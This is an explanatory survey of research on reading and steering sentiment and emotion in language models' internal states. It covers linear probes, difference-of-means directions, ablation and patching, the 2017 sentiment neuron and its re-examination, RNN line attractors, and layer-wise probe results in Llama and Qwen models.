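# Probing language models for sentiment and emotion before 2026: methods, findings and limits

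## What it means to read a feeling from a network, and to change it

To probe a neural network, a researcher trains a small, simple classifier on the numbers the network computes internally and checks what the classifier can predict from them. If a classifier trained on a language model's internal numbers can tell praise from complaint, or fear from anger, those numbers carry information about sentiment or emotion. The best-known early result, from 2017, concerned a single unit in a recurrent network. By 2025 researchers had moved on to transformers, the design behind current chatbots, and to finer labels such as gratitude and guilt. Many also altered the internal numbers while the model ran, to see whether its output changed.

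"Feeling" here means a property of text. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, use "emotion vector" for patterns that go with labelled emotional content, and state that they do not mean subjective experience. A probe's detection of sadness in a paragraph is not evidence about whether the model is sad.

### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these lists. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state. Recurrent networks, the older design, process a text step by step and keep one hidden state for all the text processed so far.

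In a transformer each layer adds to what is already there. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, write the update as a sum:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention step brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward step works on one token at a time. Both add their results to the token's hidden state, so at any depth the hidden state is the token's starting list of numbers plus everything the earlier layers have contributed. This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

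Information persists in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it, so a probe at layer 10 may pick up something that layer 2 wrote and no later layer uses. Elhage and colleagues also point out that one could rotate the stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. No single coordinate therefore has a privileged meaning, which is why most researchers studying transformers look for directions, which are weighted combinations of coordinates.

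### Sentiment, emotion categories, valence and arousal

Sentiment is the positive or negative attitude a text expresses, usually recorded as one of two labels. An emotion category is a named emotion such as anger, fear or joy. Psychologists also place emotions on continuous scales, including valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to excited. Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, but anger usually has much higher arousal.

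In ordinary writing, the attitude a text expresses can differ from the emotion it reports. A reviewer who praises a horror film for being terrifying expresses a positive attitude but reports an unpleasant emotion. Khan and colleagues keep the two separate by building a valence direction from emotion labels alone, with joy, love, excitement and gratitude on one side and sadness, anger, fear and disgust on the other. They then compare it with a direction derived from sentiment labels.

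Because of this overlap, some accuracy figures overstate how well a probe distinguishes emotions. Suppose a probe classifies examples into those eight emotions, all equally common, but can only separate pleasant from unpleasant. Guessing among the four emotions in the correct half would give it 25% accuracy, twice the chance rate of 12.5%, without it having learned anything specific to any one emotion.

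Five collections of labelled text recur in the literature:

- Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST): 10,662 one-sentence film reviews with human sentiment labels on every phrase, by the count of Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*.
- IMDB: 50,000 longer film reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half positive and half negative.
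- GoEmotions: about 58,000 Reddit comments, which annotators sorted into 27 emotion categories and a neutral one.
- crowd-enVENT: 6,800 short descriptions of emotional events, with the emotion the writers reported (out of 13) and their ratings of the event on 23 scales, such as how sudden it was.
- EmpatheticDialogues: about 25,000 conversations between two people, each about a situation that one of them described to fit one of 32 emotion words.

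### Reading: the probe and the difference of means

The linear probe in its usual form comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked with image classifiers. They took the hidden state h at layer k and trained a classifier of the form

f(h) = softmax(Wh + b)

where W holds one row of weights per class, b holds one constant per class, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts only W and b. The network itself stays frozen, and Alain and Bengio suggest thinking of the probes as thermometers placed at many points in it.

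With two classes, the probability of "positive" simplifies to 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))), where w is now the positive row minus the negative row and b is the same difference between the two constants. The probe computes the weighted sum w·h and compares it with a threshold, so a two-class linear probe amounts to a direction w and that threshold.

The probe is kept simple because a powerful classifier could work out the sentiment for itself from almost any encoding of the text. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between containing information and making it usable by comparing a picture of a lion with the raw data of the image file. The raw data contain at least as much information, but only the picture would help someone who needs to escape the lion. A deep layer cannot hold more information about the input than earlier layers pass to it, but probes often do better with depth because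 deeper layers put the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, probe error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. A label is "decodable" if a probe can recover it, whether or not the network uses it.

In one of their experiments, on handwritten digits, the random layers of an untrained network cut probe error from 8% to 2%. Raw accuracy therefore calls for caution, since a good score can come largely from the probe and the input rather than from anything the network learned. One response is to use control tasks, which measure how much a probe can learn by itself by training it on random labels.

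The difference of means is an even simpler recipe. Average the hidden states of the positive texts, average those of the negative texts, and subtract:

d = mean(h over positive texts) − mean(h over negative texts)

Dividing d by its length gives a unit vector v, and the projection h·v gives any new text a score. But d contains everything that differs on average between the two piles. If the positive reviews are longer, d is partly a direction for review length. Trained probes have a similar problem. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give the example of a probe for French, which can also learn to detect text about men if the French texts in its training data are mostly about men.

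### Concepts as directions

Both recipes rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store concepts as directions. The idea goes back to word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the version that made the term popular. In it, a hidden state is a sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, where each w is the direction of a feature and each x is how strongly that feature is present. A network can use any amount of non-linear computation to work out that "not bad" is mild praise, as long as it stores the result along a direction.

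"Toy Models of Superposition" describes toy networks that stored more features than they had dimensions by using directions nearly at right angles, an arrangement called superposition. If language models do this too, deleting a sentiment direction also removes a small part of every feature whose direction overlaps slightly with it.

Park and colleagues found that the linear representation hypothesis has at least three meanings: that differences between matched pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen", lie along a shared line; that a linear probe can measure a concept; and that adding a vector can change a concept while leaving others alone. They proved that the three fit together under a suitable definition of angle and distance. However, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that the proof covers only the last layer, just before the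 model picks a word, whereas experiments on sentiment and much else get their clearest results in the middle layers, a mismatch nobody has explained.

The linear representation hypothesis is false as a claim about all features, because some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If it covers only some features, it is nearly impossible to refute, since any failure can be called an exception. Lee and colleagues conclude that it becomes testable only for a named model, layer, feature and dataset. The choice of feature can decide whether a probe succeeds. In a model trained on games of Othello, probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. A failed emotion probe could likewise mean that the experimenter's emotion categories don't match the model's. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026)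 goes further and treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

A direction that can be used to detect or change sentiment or emotion is evidence about only one label, in one model, at one layer, on one kind of text. Extending the result to any other label, model, layer or kind of text requires a separate experiment.

### Changing: steering, ablation and patching

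Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The sign of α sets the intended direction of change in the text, and its size sets the strength of the push. Because hidden states vary in length, the same α can have a slight effect on one model and severely disrupt another. Khan and colleagues therefore set the push at 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the length of the hidden state it acts on.

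Directional ablation deletes the part of the hidden state that lies along v, where v has unit length:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Projecting the result back onto v gives h·v − h·v = 0, so every text now gets the same score along v. The part of h at right angles to v does not change.

Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal activity on one text with activity saved from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers save the model's activity on the Louvre prompt, then run the Colosseum prompt and overwrite one chosen piece of its activity with the saved version. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that piece carries something about which landmark the text names. The test doesn't detect what the prompts share, such as being in English and asking for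 a place. For sentiment, Tigges and colleagues use pairs such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible".

The clean run uses the prompt that produces the behaviour under study, and the corrupted run uses an altered version of that prompt. Copying a component's activity from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. For example, if the behaviour needs both components A and B, restoring A alone will not bring it back, but corrupting A alone will disrupt it.

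A patch can also be confined to one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, write the patch from text A into text B as

h′ = h_B + (h_A·v − h_B·v)v

which makes the family resemblance plain. All these edits move the hidden state along v. Steering moves it by an amount the experimenter picks, ablation moves it until the score is zero, and patching moves it until the score equals that of another real text.

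### Three questions and a three-number model

Work on sentiment and emotion in language models has to establish separately whether a probe can recover the information, whether changing it changes the output, and whether the model relies on it in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues draw a similar distinction between forming a representation and using it, and criticize the literature for often conflating the two. An edit that changes the output doesn't show that the model ordinarily relies on the information, because the edit can push the model into a state that no natural text would produce.

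The answers can differ even in a model whose hidden state is just three numbers, (a, b, c). This example is adapted from a toy network by Makelov and colleagues. In natural text, a and b both equal the sentiment, +1 for positive and −1 for negative, and c is always 0. The output is the sign of b + 2c. A positive text gives (1, 1, 0), so b + 2c = 1 and the model outputs "positive".

| Edit to a positive text | Hidden state | b + 2c | Output |
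|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | positive |
| set a to −1 | (−1, 1, 0) | 1 | positive |
| delete b | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | no answer |
| set c to −1 | (1, 1, −1) | −1 | negative |
| delete c | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | positive |

Probes on a and b are both right every time, so you cannot tell from probe accuracy which one affects the output. The variable a has no effect because it does not appear in the output rule, whereas deleting b destroys the answer.

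The coordinate c is the odd one. It is 0 for every text, so a probe on it can only guess. Yet setting it to −1 turns a positive answer negative, and it has twice the leverage of b. Someone who had only steered along c would report a powerful sentiment control, correctly, and might go on to say that the model tracks sentiment there, which is wrong. Deleting c, or patching it from a negative text, changes nothing, because there was never anything in it. (A direction that mixes a and c passes both a probe and a patching test, which is how some misleading patching results arise.)

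In a real model, nobody can see the output rule. A researcher who computed the difference of means in this example would get (2, 2, 0), a direction that is half b and half a, even though a doesn't affect the output. Steering along this direction and ablating it would both work, but only because of b, and neither experiment would reveal that a has no effect.

Deletion can also mislead in the opposite direction. If the output rule is changed to the sign of a + b + 2c, the model uses both a and b, but deleting either one leaves the other to give the right answer. An experimenter who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same pattern in real transformers, where backup components compensate for an ablated one. In one study they cite, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

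## Recurrent networks: the "sentiment neuron" of 2017 and its re-examination

The best-known early result came from a recurrent network trained without sentiment labels. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained it to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) of Amazon product reviews. One pass through 82 million reviews, about 38 billion bytes, took a month on four graphics processors. They chose reviews to test whether a network trained only to predict characters would also learn about sentiment.

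### One unit out of 4,096

The network is a variant of the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, and has 4,096 units. Each unit stores one number, its cell value. In an ordinary LSTM, every new byte changes a unit as follows:

new cell value = f × old cell value + i × proposed value

output = o × tanh(new cell value)

Here f, i and o are "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step from the incoming byte and the previous outputs of all the units. When f stays near 1 and i stays near 0, a unit's number barely changes over a long stretch of text.

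To test for sentiment, Radford and colleagues ran each text through the network, took the 4,096 cell values after the last byte and trained a linear probe on them. They added an L1 penalty, which means that the training of the probe minimises

prediction error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₄₀₉₆|)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Any weight that improves the predictions by less than it adds to the penalty shrinks to exactly zero.

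The probe reached 91.8% accuracy on SST, compared with the previous best of 90.2% from an ensemble of 30 models. According to *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, the probe needed only 11 labelled examples to match one well-known earlier system and 232 to match the ensemble, both of which had trained on 6,920.

The team then noticed that the penalised probe used surprisingly few units, and that most of its predictive power came from one of them. After the network processed an IMDB review, this unit's value fell into one of two well-separated clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 units.

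Radford and colleagues took the small gap to mean that this one unit's value holds almost all the sentiment information the model retains. That is a fair description of the unit, but it gives little information about the other 4,095. The 0.58-point gap measures only what those units add once this unit's value is known, so they could contain a full second copy of the information and still add nothing. The L1 penalty also hides copies. If one unit carries sentiment strongly and a hundred others carry it weakly, predicting sentiment from the strong unit takes the least total weight, so the penalty leads the classifier to keep that unit and drop the rest.

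As the network processes text, the unit's value shifts sharply at words such as "best" and "horrendous" and at the ends of sentences. In "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value drops after "lost" and drops further at the end, although "in the film" has no sentiment of its own.

An LSTM's gates multiply each unit's value separately, so its individual units can have a privileged meaning, unlike the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream. Radford and colleagues suggest that this may encourage the network to give a concept its own unit, but they leave the question open. For the version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* submitted to ICLR 2018, they trained a second, nearly identical network, and its best single unit scored 92.42% on IMDB, so the unit wasn't a fluke of one training run.

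### The plateau on Yelp

The results were weaker on Yelp, a set of 598,000 reviews of restaurants and other businesses. Accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, and using 10,000 times as many raised it by little more than one percentage point. With all the labels, the probe reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% reached by a linear classifier that counted short word sequences.

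A single dominant unit would explain much of this pattern, because a handful of labels is enough to find the unit and set a threshold, and a linear probe then has little left to learn. Radford and colleagues also give as a reason that business reviews discuss hospitality and location, which rarely come up in product reviews, and they suspect that a byte-level network mostly retains the last few sentences of a long text.

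### Writing with the unit held fixed

Because the network predicts text, it can also generate it, and Radford and colleagues had it write reviews while they held the sentiment unit at +1 or −1. This is an early example of what researchers now call steering, although it overwrites a single unit, while later methods add a direction to the model's activations.

Radford and colleagues printed five reviews for each setting. Those written at +1 are cheerful ("Best hammock ever!"). All five written at −1 complain about something, but three begin with praise, such as "Great little item" and "great product but no seller". Radford and colleagues attributed this to the training data, which contained more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

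The samples make it very likely that the unit influences the output, but they don't show how much. Nobody counted what share of reviews were negative with the unit set to −1, or compared it with the share when the unit was left alone. This comparison matters most for the positive samples, because a network trained mainly on five-star reviews would write mostly positive ones anyway. Even if every sample had the intended sentiment, that wouldn't show whether the network relies on this unit when it runs normally.

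### Deleting the unit from the classifier

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much the probe depends on the sentiment unit. They trained new probes on the network that Radford and colleagues had released, using all the units, all except the sentiment unit, and the sentiment unit alone. Besides SST and IMDB, they used two sets of short reviews, MR (films) and CR (products).

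| Accuracy of the probe (%) | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Sentiment unit deleted | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the unit lowers accuracy by at most 0.66 points. On SST, accuracy rises by 0.11 points, which is about two sentences in the test set, so it is safer to say that the deletion made no difference there. Donnelly and Roegiest instead take the rise as a sign that the unit hinders the probe on SST.

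The results in the bottom row weaken the original claim more. On IMDB, where Radford and colleagues made their comparison, the unit alone scores within a point of the full set. On the three datasets of short reviews, it scores about three points lower. On SST, the error rate rises from 8.24% to 11.48%, an increase of nearly two fifths.

Donnelly and Roegiest also trained a probe on each of 1,000 random sets of 100 units. Most of these probes beat the sentiment unit on SST. Only about 24 of the sets would be expected to include that unit, so its presence can't explain the result.

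Units that each carry little information about sentiment can match the sentiment unit when combined. Suppose each of 100 units carries a faint trace of sentiment plus noise, and on its own is right just under 55% of the time. If the noise is normally distributed and independent from unit to unit, adding the units up cancels most of it, and the sum is right about 88.5% of the time, the same as the sentiment unit. The noise in a real network is not independent, but the arithmetic shows how little each unit needs to carry. It is still remarkable that one unit equals a hundred others, but a probe can also find sentiment elsewhere in the network.

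In a separate experiment, adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence cut the all-units probe's accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to guessing. Adding "Terrible" cut it to 72.16%. One extra word had little effect on accuracy for long IMDB reviews, but ten reduced it to 50.30% for "Wonderful" and 53.17% for "Terrible".

Part of the problem is that the probe reads the network's state only after the last byte, when the network's task is to predict what comes next. After "Wonderful", more praise is likely, whatever the reviewer wrote earlier. When Donnelly and Roegiest averaged each unit's value over the whole text and trained a probe on the averages, accuracy on SST stayed at about 89% with either word added. So the earlier states still held the sentiment of the original sentence, but the final state was a poor summary of it, much as Radford and colleagues had suspected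 from the Yelp results.

### Deleting a unit from the running network

In the deletion experiment, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment unit only from the probe's input and left the language model unchanged. The unit still ran at every byte, and its output fed into the gates of all the other units. Some of the sentiment that the probe found in those other units may therefore have come from the sentiment unit.

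Their experiment therefore shows that the information is redundant, but not whether the network relies on the unit. The direct test would be to hold the unit at zero while the network processes reviews, and measure how much worse it predicts the next byte or check whether it still continues an angry review in an angry tone. None of these studies included that test.

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of switching off single units, though for grammatical number rather than sentiment. Their model was a two-layer LSTM with 1,300 units, trained on Wikipedia text. They gave it sentence openings such as "The boys near the car" and checked whether it rated "greet" as more likely than "greets". They then repeated the test with each unit in turn set to zero while the model ran.

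Two units stood out. Zeroing one cut accuracy from 92.0% to 48.0% on sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun between the subject and the verb. Zeroing the other cut accuracy from 87.2% to 54.2% on sentences with a singular subject and a plural noun in that position.

A linear probe could still recover the subject's number from the network's other units, but only until the model read "car". Those units then switched to the number of the latest noun, so the probe's predictions were wrong. The two special units kept the subject's number until the verb arrived.

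Lakretz and colleagues thus found two units that a probe did not need at one moment but that the model needed a few words later. The sentiment unit might be similar, or the network might work well without it. The accuracy of a retrained probe is consistent with both possibilities.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, list two problems with zeroing a unit in a trained network. Backup units can hide the effect of removing it. Also, because the network was trained with the unit in place, removing it can show what the finished network depends on, but not whether the network had to develop such a unit to perform well.

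To get at the second question they changed the training itself. Working with image classifiers, they defined how selective a unit is for one class as

selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ is the unit's average activity for its favourite class and m₂ its average for all the others. The score runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to everything, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one class. They then penalised selectivity during training. One network could do with 2.5 times less of it at no cost in accuracy, and with almost none at a cost of about two percentage points. Another became more than two points more accurate with less selectivity. Rewarding selectivity, on the other hand, made the networks worse.

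In image classifiers, then, units that respond to a single class seem to be an unnecessary by-product of training. It is unknown whether the same is true of sentiment units in a language model. Testing this would require training a second network on the same reviews with a penalty against sentiment units.

A companion paper from the same year, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), treats the sentiment neuron as a case of researchers trusting an appealing story about one unit. Leavitt and Morcos write that Donnelly and Roegiest showed that ablating the neuron barely affects the network's ability to detect sentiment. This overstates the evidence, because the ablation left the network itself unchanged. They make a sounder recommendation, which is to compare the damage from deleting single units with the damage from deleting directions spread across many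 units. Researchers later deleted sentiment directions in transformers, though not to make that comparison.

### A line of stable states

All the experiments so far read or overwrite the numbers in the hidden state. One can also study the rule a recurrent network uses to update that state. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) did this in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. Their networks were classifiers trained directly on labelled reviews, not language models. After the last word, each network multiplied its hidden state by a fixed set of output weights to classify the review as positive or negative.

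Write the rule as

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where h is the hidden state and x the incoming word. The first step was to look for fixed points, states that stay put when no word comes in, so that h ≈ F(h, 0). A computer search found about 500 approximate ones in each network. They could have been anywhere in a space of hundreds of dimensions, but they lay along a single, slightly curved line, and the line pointed in the direction of the output weights.

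The next step was to see what happens near the line. Close to a fixed point, a small displacement Δh follows an approximately linear rule:

Δhₜ ≈ A Δhₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

The matrix B gives the immediate push from a word, and the matrix A determines how that push changes over later steps. Each step multiplies a displacement along an eigenvector of A by a number λ, so after k words λᵏ of it remains. In nearly all directions λ was well below 1 and the push died out quickly. In one direction, along the line, λ was so close to 1 that the push decayed with a time constant of around 1,000 words. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so some 84% of the first word's effect would survive to the end. In the next-slowest directions, with time constants of about 100 words, 17% would survive.

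Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that recurrent networks trained to classify sentiment keep a running tally as they read, stored as the position of the network's state along a line. "Amazing" moves the state towards the positive end, "horrible" moves it towards the negative end, and neutral words hardly move it. The position after the last word determines the classification. They call this a line attractor, because the state returns to the line when pushed off it but stays where it ends up when pushed along it. They found line attractors in four recurrent designs trained on three datasets, with some deviation in the simplest design.

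Probing could not have produced this account, because a probe does not use F or the network's output weights. The analysis of dynamics uses both to describe how a word changes the state, how long the change lasts and how it affects the output. In the three-number example of the previous section, this analysis would have shown immediately that the variable a is useless, because the output rule ignores it.

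The method has limits. The linear rule is off by about 10% at each step, and these errors accumulate, so a linear copy of the network classifies whole reviews much worse than the original. More importantly, these networks had to classify sentiment, so it is no surprise that they use it. The 2017 language model has no sentiment output to trace the unit to, because it outputs the next byte, which also depends on everything else in the text.

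A running tally of positive and negative words also can't be the whole mechanism, because it ignores word order. Word counts alone work well on IMDB, where a classifier using them scored 88.53% and beat all four recurrent designs. But on Yelp the best recurrent network scored 95.84%, against 93.37% for word counts, and phrases like "not bad" may well explain the difference.

In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) found that words like "not" and "extremely" push the network's state off the line, into a region where the next words have a different effect. After "not", a positive word lowers the tally, or at least raises it less. The effect of "not" fades as the state drifts back to the line over the next five to ten words.

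Nearly all of these sideways pushes lay in one plane. To check that the network needs that plane, at each word Maheswaranathan and Sussillo deleted the part of the hidden state that lay in it. The network still counted good and bad words but no longer handled "not" and "extremely" properly. The sentiment neuron lacks this kind of evidence, which comes from editing the running network with a specific prediction about what should break and what should survive.

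The plane had been easy to miss because it accounts for so little of the variation in the hidden states that it didn't show up in the first two principal components, the directions in which the states vary most. A plot of those two components alone would have shown only the line.

They also found a milder form of the "Wonderful" effect. A sentiment word shifts the prediction strongly at first, but part of the shift fades over about the next 50 words, which gives the last words of a review extra weight. Adding 50 blank tokens to the end of each review removed this extra weight and lowered accuracy by only 0.05 points. The difference in training probably explains the contrast with the collapse on SST, since these classifiers learned from labels for whole reviews, while the 2017 network learned only to predict the next character.

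Whether the stable states form a line depends on the labels. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, trained similar networks to predict star ratings and found a plane of stable states instead of a line. One dimension roughly tracked how positive the words were and the other how strong, so "horrible" had a different effect from several uses of "poor", and "okay" counted as evidence for three stars. When they trained networks on two GoEmotions labels, admiration and approval, and balanced the data so that all four combinations were equally common, the networks accumulated evidence for each label separately. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) extends this approach to networks that identify what a user is asking for.

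A network trained on two-way labels thus stores sentiment as one number partly because the task requires only one. Aitken and colleagues add that tallying alone can't solve a task like language modelling, though it may be part of the solution. This analysis is also harder to apply to transformers, which don't pass a single state from word to word, and research on them went back to probes.

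## Classifiers trained on the hidden states of transformers

The recurrent network of 2017 had one obvious place to attach a probe, its state after the last byte. A transformer has a hidden state for every token at every layer, so a model with 32 layers computes 1,600 of them for a 50-token review. A probe's accuracy depends heavily on which of these states the researcher picks.

Most researchers train the classifier on the hidden state of the last token. In the models behind chatbots, a token can draw information only from itself and the tokens before it, so only the last token has access to the whole text, as *Beyond Generative Decoding* (2026) explains. Its hidden state may still leave out relevant information, because the model's task at that point is to predict the next token.

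### Layers and pooling in the Llama models

In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers and inputs on three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters (1B, 3B and 8B). They used SST, IMDB, a third set of film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, and the Emotion dataset, in which each tweet is labelled joy, sadness, anger, fear, love or surprise. At each layer they trained up to twelve kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to small neural networks. The input was either the last token's hidden state or a "pooled" summary of all the tokens' hidden states, such as the mean, highest or lowest value of each coordinate. One summary joined all three end to end.

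| Best accuracy in % (layer) | Last token | Pooled tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SST, 1B model | 93.52 (8) | 94.50 (10) |
| SST, 8B model | 95.33 (14) | 96.05 (3) |
| IMDB, 1B model | 90.09 (8) | 94.00 (8) |
| IMDB, 8B model | 92.73 (11) | 95.79 (4) |
| Emotion, 1B model | 68.30 (7) | 78.80 (1 and 10) |
| Emotion, 8B model | 68.85 (4) | 86.85 (0) |

Di Palma and colleagues conclude that positive and negative sentiment is clearest in the middle layers and emotion in the early ones. The sentiment result holds for probes on the last token but not for probes on pooled tokens. In the 8B model, the best pooled probe on SST used layer 3 of 32. It beat the second-best, at layer 14, by 0.06 points, a difference of one sentence in a test set of 1,821.

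Classifiers trained on the last token's hidden state are often most accurate in the middle layers, probably because sentiment information takes several layers to reach that token. In "The acting was superb from start to finish", the hidden state of "finish" initially contains no information about "superb", which attention has to carry over from the earlier token. If the review says "not bad", an earlier layer must first combine the two words. Most of this transfer is complete by the middle layers. In the final layers, the hidden state is increasingly devoted to predicting the next word, and accuracy often falls slightly. A classifier trained on the average of all tokens' hidden states can use "superb" from the first layer, because averaging combines the tokens without relying on attention.

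On the Emotion dataset, the best probe of the 8B model used the output of the first of its 32 layers (numbered layer 0). The model has done little processing by that point, so the probe may depend mostly on emotional words.

Max pooling, which takes the highest value of each coordinate, is non-linear, so a linear classifier trained on its output is no longer a linear probe of any one hidden state. How much the pooling method matters depends on the labels. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) pooled jointly over tokens and layers in the 3B Llama model. On SST, simple pooling scored 92.3% and an attention network with 35 million parameters scored 95.4%. On the Emotion dataset, the two methods scored 69.2% and 87.7%.

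### The effect of the prompt

The best layer also depends on what the model has been asked to do. Tak and colleagues used prompts that asked for the emotion, and found that probe accuracy rose until about layer 10 and then stayed level. Di Palma and colleagues used the bare text and found emotion in early layers. In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) tried to explain this disagreement. They trained logistic regression probes on the last token of the 8B Llama model, using the same tweets as Di Palma and colleagues. With the bare tweet, accuracy peaked at 57% at layer 3 and then gradually fell to 54%. With the question "What is the emotion expressed in the following context?" before the tweet, accuracy rose to 81% at layer 25.

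Their explanation is that the later layers maintain and sharpen the emotion when the model is about to name it, and otherwise replace it with whatever helps predict the next word. But a wordier request to infer the emotion gave a peak of only 58%, about the same as no question, which fits this explanation badly. They included the wordier request to check whether length alone helps, and it doesn't. The result also shows that asking for the emotion is not enough, and that something about the short question's wording matters.

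The layers where valence appears also vary by model. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports that valence is clear in the early layers of Gemma-4-E4B and fades later, while in Apertus-8B it is absent early and appears at mid-depth. Findings that place sentiment in the middle layers therefore apply to particular models, prompts and ways of reading tokens, not to transformers in general.

### The gain over prompting

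Di Palma and colleagues write in their abstract that their probes improve accuracy by "up to 14%" over prompting (asking the model for the label), but none of the comparisons in their results gives that number. The table below compares the best of their three prompts with the best probe.

| Best prompt → best probe (%) | SST | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B model | 72.1 → 94.5 | 69.0 → 94.0 | 69.2 → 89.4 | 34.8 → 78.8 |
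| 3B model | 91.5 → 95.9 | 93.1 → 95.2 | 87.4 → 90.9 | 46.5 → 82.2 |
| 8B model | 93.4 → 96.1 | 94.6 → 95.8 | 90.2 → 92.0 | 56.1 → 86.9 |

For two-way sentiment, the gain from probing is 20 to 25 points in the smallest model and only one to three in the largest. These figures probably overstate the gain, because the prompts were weak. The few-shot prompt for sentiment contained only two examples. Chain-of-thought prompting normally has the model write out its reasoning, but here the model was told to reason privately and output only a number. With that prompt, the 1B model scored exactly 50% on both IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes, which is what it would score by giving every review the same label.

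The probes, on the other hand, had thousands of labelled examples. Di Palma and colleagues also describe only a training set and a test set, with no validation set for choosing the layer, pooling method and classifier. Twelve classifiers, six pooling methods and 32 layers make 2,304 combinations, and the best result among them will be partly due to luck. On SST, a single accuracy near 95% varies by about half a point by chance, so luck could account for a good part of a gain of one to three points.

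An ordinary supervised classifier does about as well as the probes. DeBERTa, a 418-million-parameter model fine-tuned for each task, scored 96.0% on SST and 87.7% on the Emotion dataset. The probes do save memory, however, because users can remove all the layers above the probe. The 14-point difference is weak evidence about the model because it mixes the effects of model size, prompt and training labels.

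### A larger corpus, and emotion that stays readable

For *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) wanted far more examples of each emotion, so they used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to sort 300,000 Reddit comments into anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. Many comments were neutral, so they also had the model rewrite some of the neutral ones to express an emotion and write about 60,000 new posts. The resulting corpus has over 400,000 utterances. Of the roughly 30,000 that express fear, fewer than 7,000 are unaltered Reddit comments.

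They then trained probes on the last token in seven Qwen3 and Llama models. The probes had two layers, so they are not linear. On a test set with equal numbers of each label, where guessing gives 14.3%, accuracy at different depths was:

| Depth in the network | Qwen3-4B (%) | Llama 3.2-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (before the first layer) | 14.3 | 14.4 |
| 25% | 63.6 | 73.6 |
| 50% | 72.1 | 77.6 |
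| 75% | 79.8 | 77.0 |
| 100% | 78.8 | 76.7 |

The first row is for the last token's hidden state before the first layer, when it contains nothing about the rest of the text. That token was probably also the same every time, because the chat format ends each message with a fixed marker. The row therefore doesn't contradict the strong early-layer results of Di Palma and colleagues, which measure something different.

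The probes' advantage over prompting again shrank as models got larger. In the Qwen3 family, it fell from 20.7 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 1.9 at 8 billion, and in the 8B Llama model it was 0.4. Zhang and Zhong infer that larger models already express most of the information in their answers.

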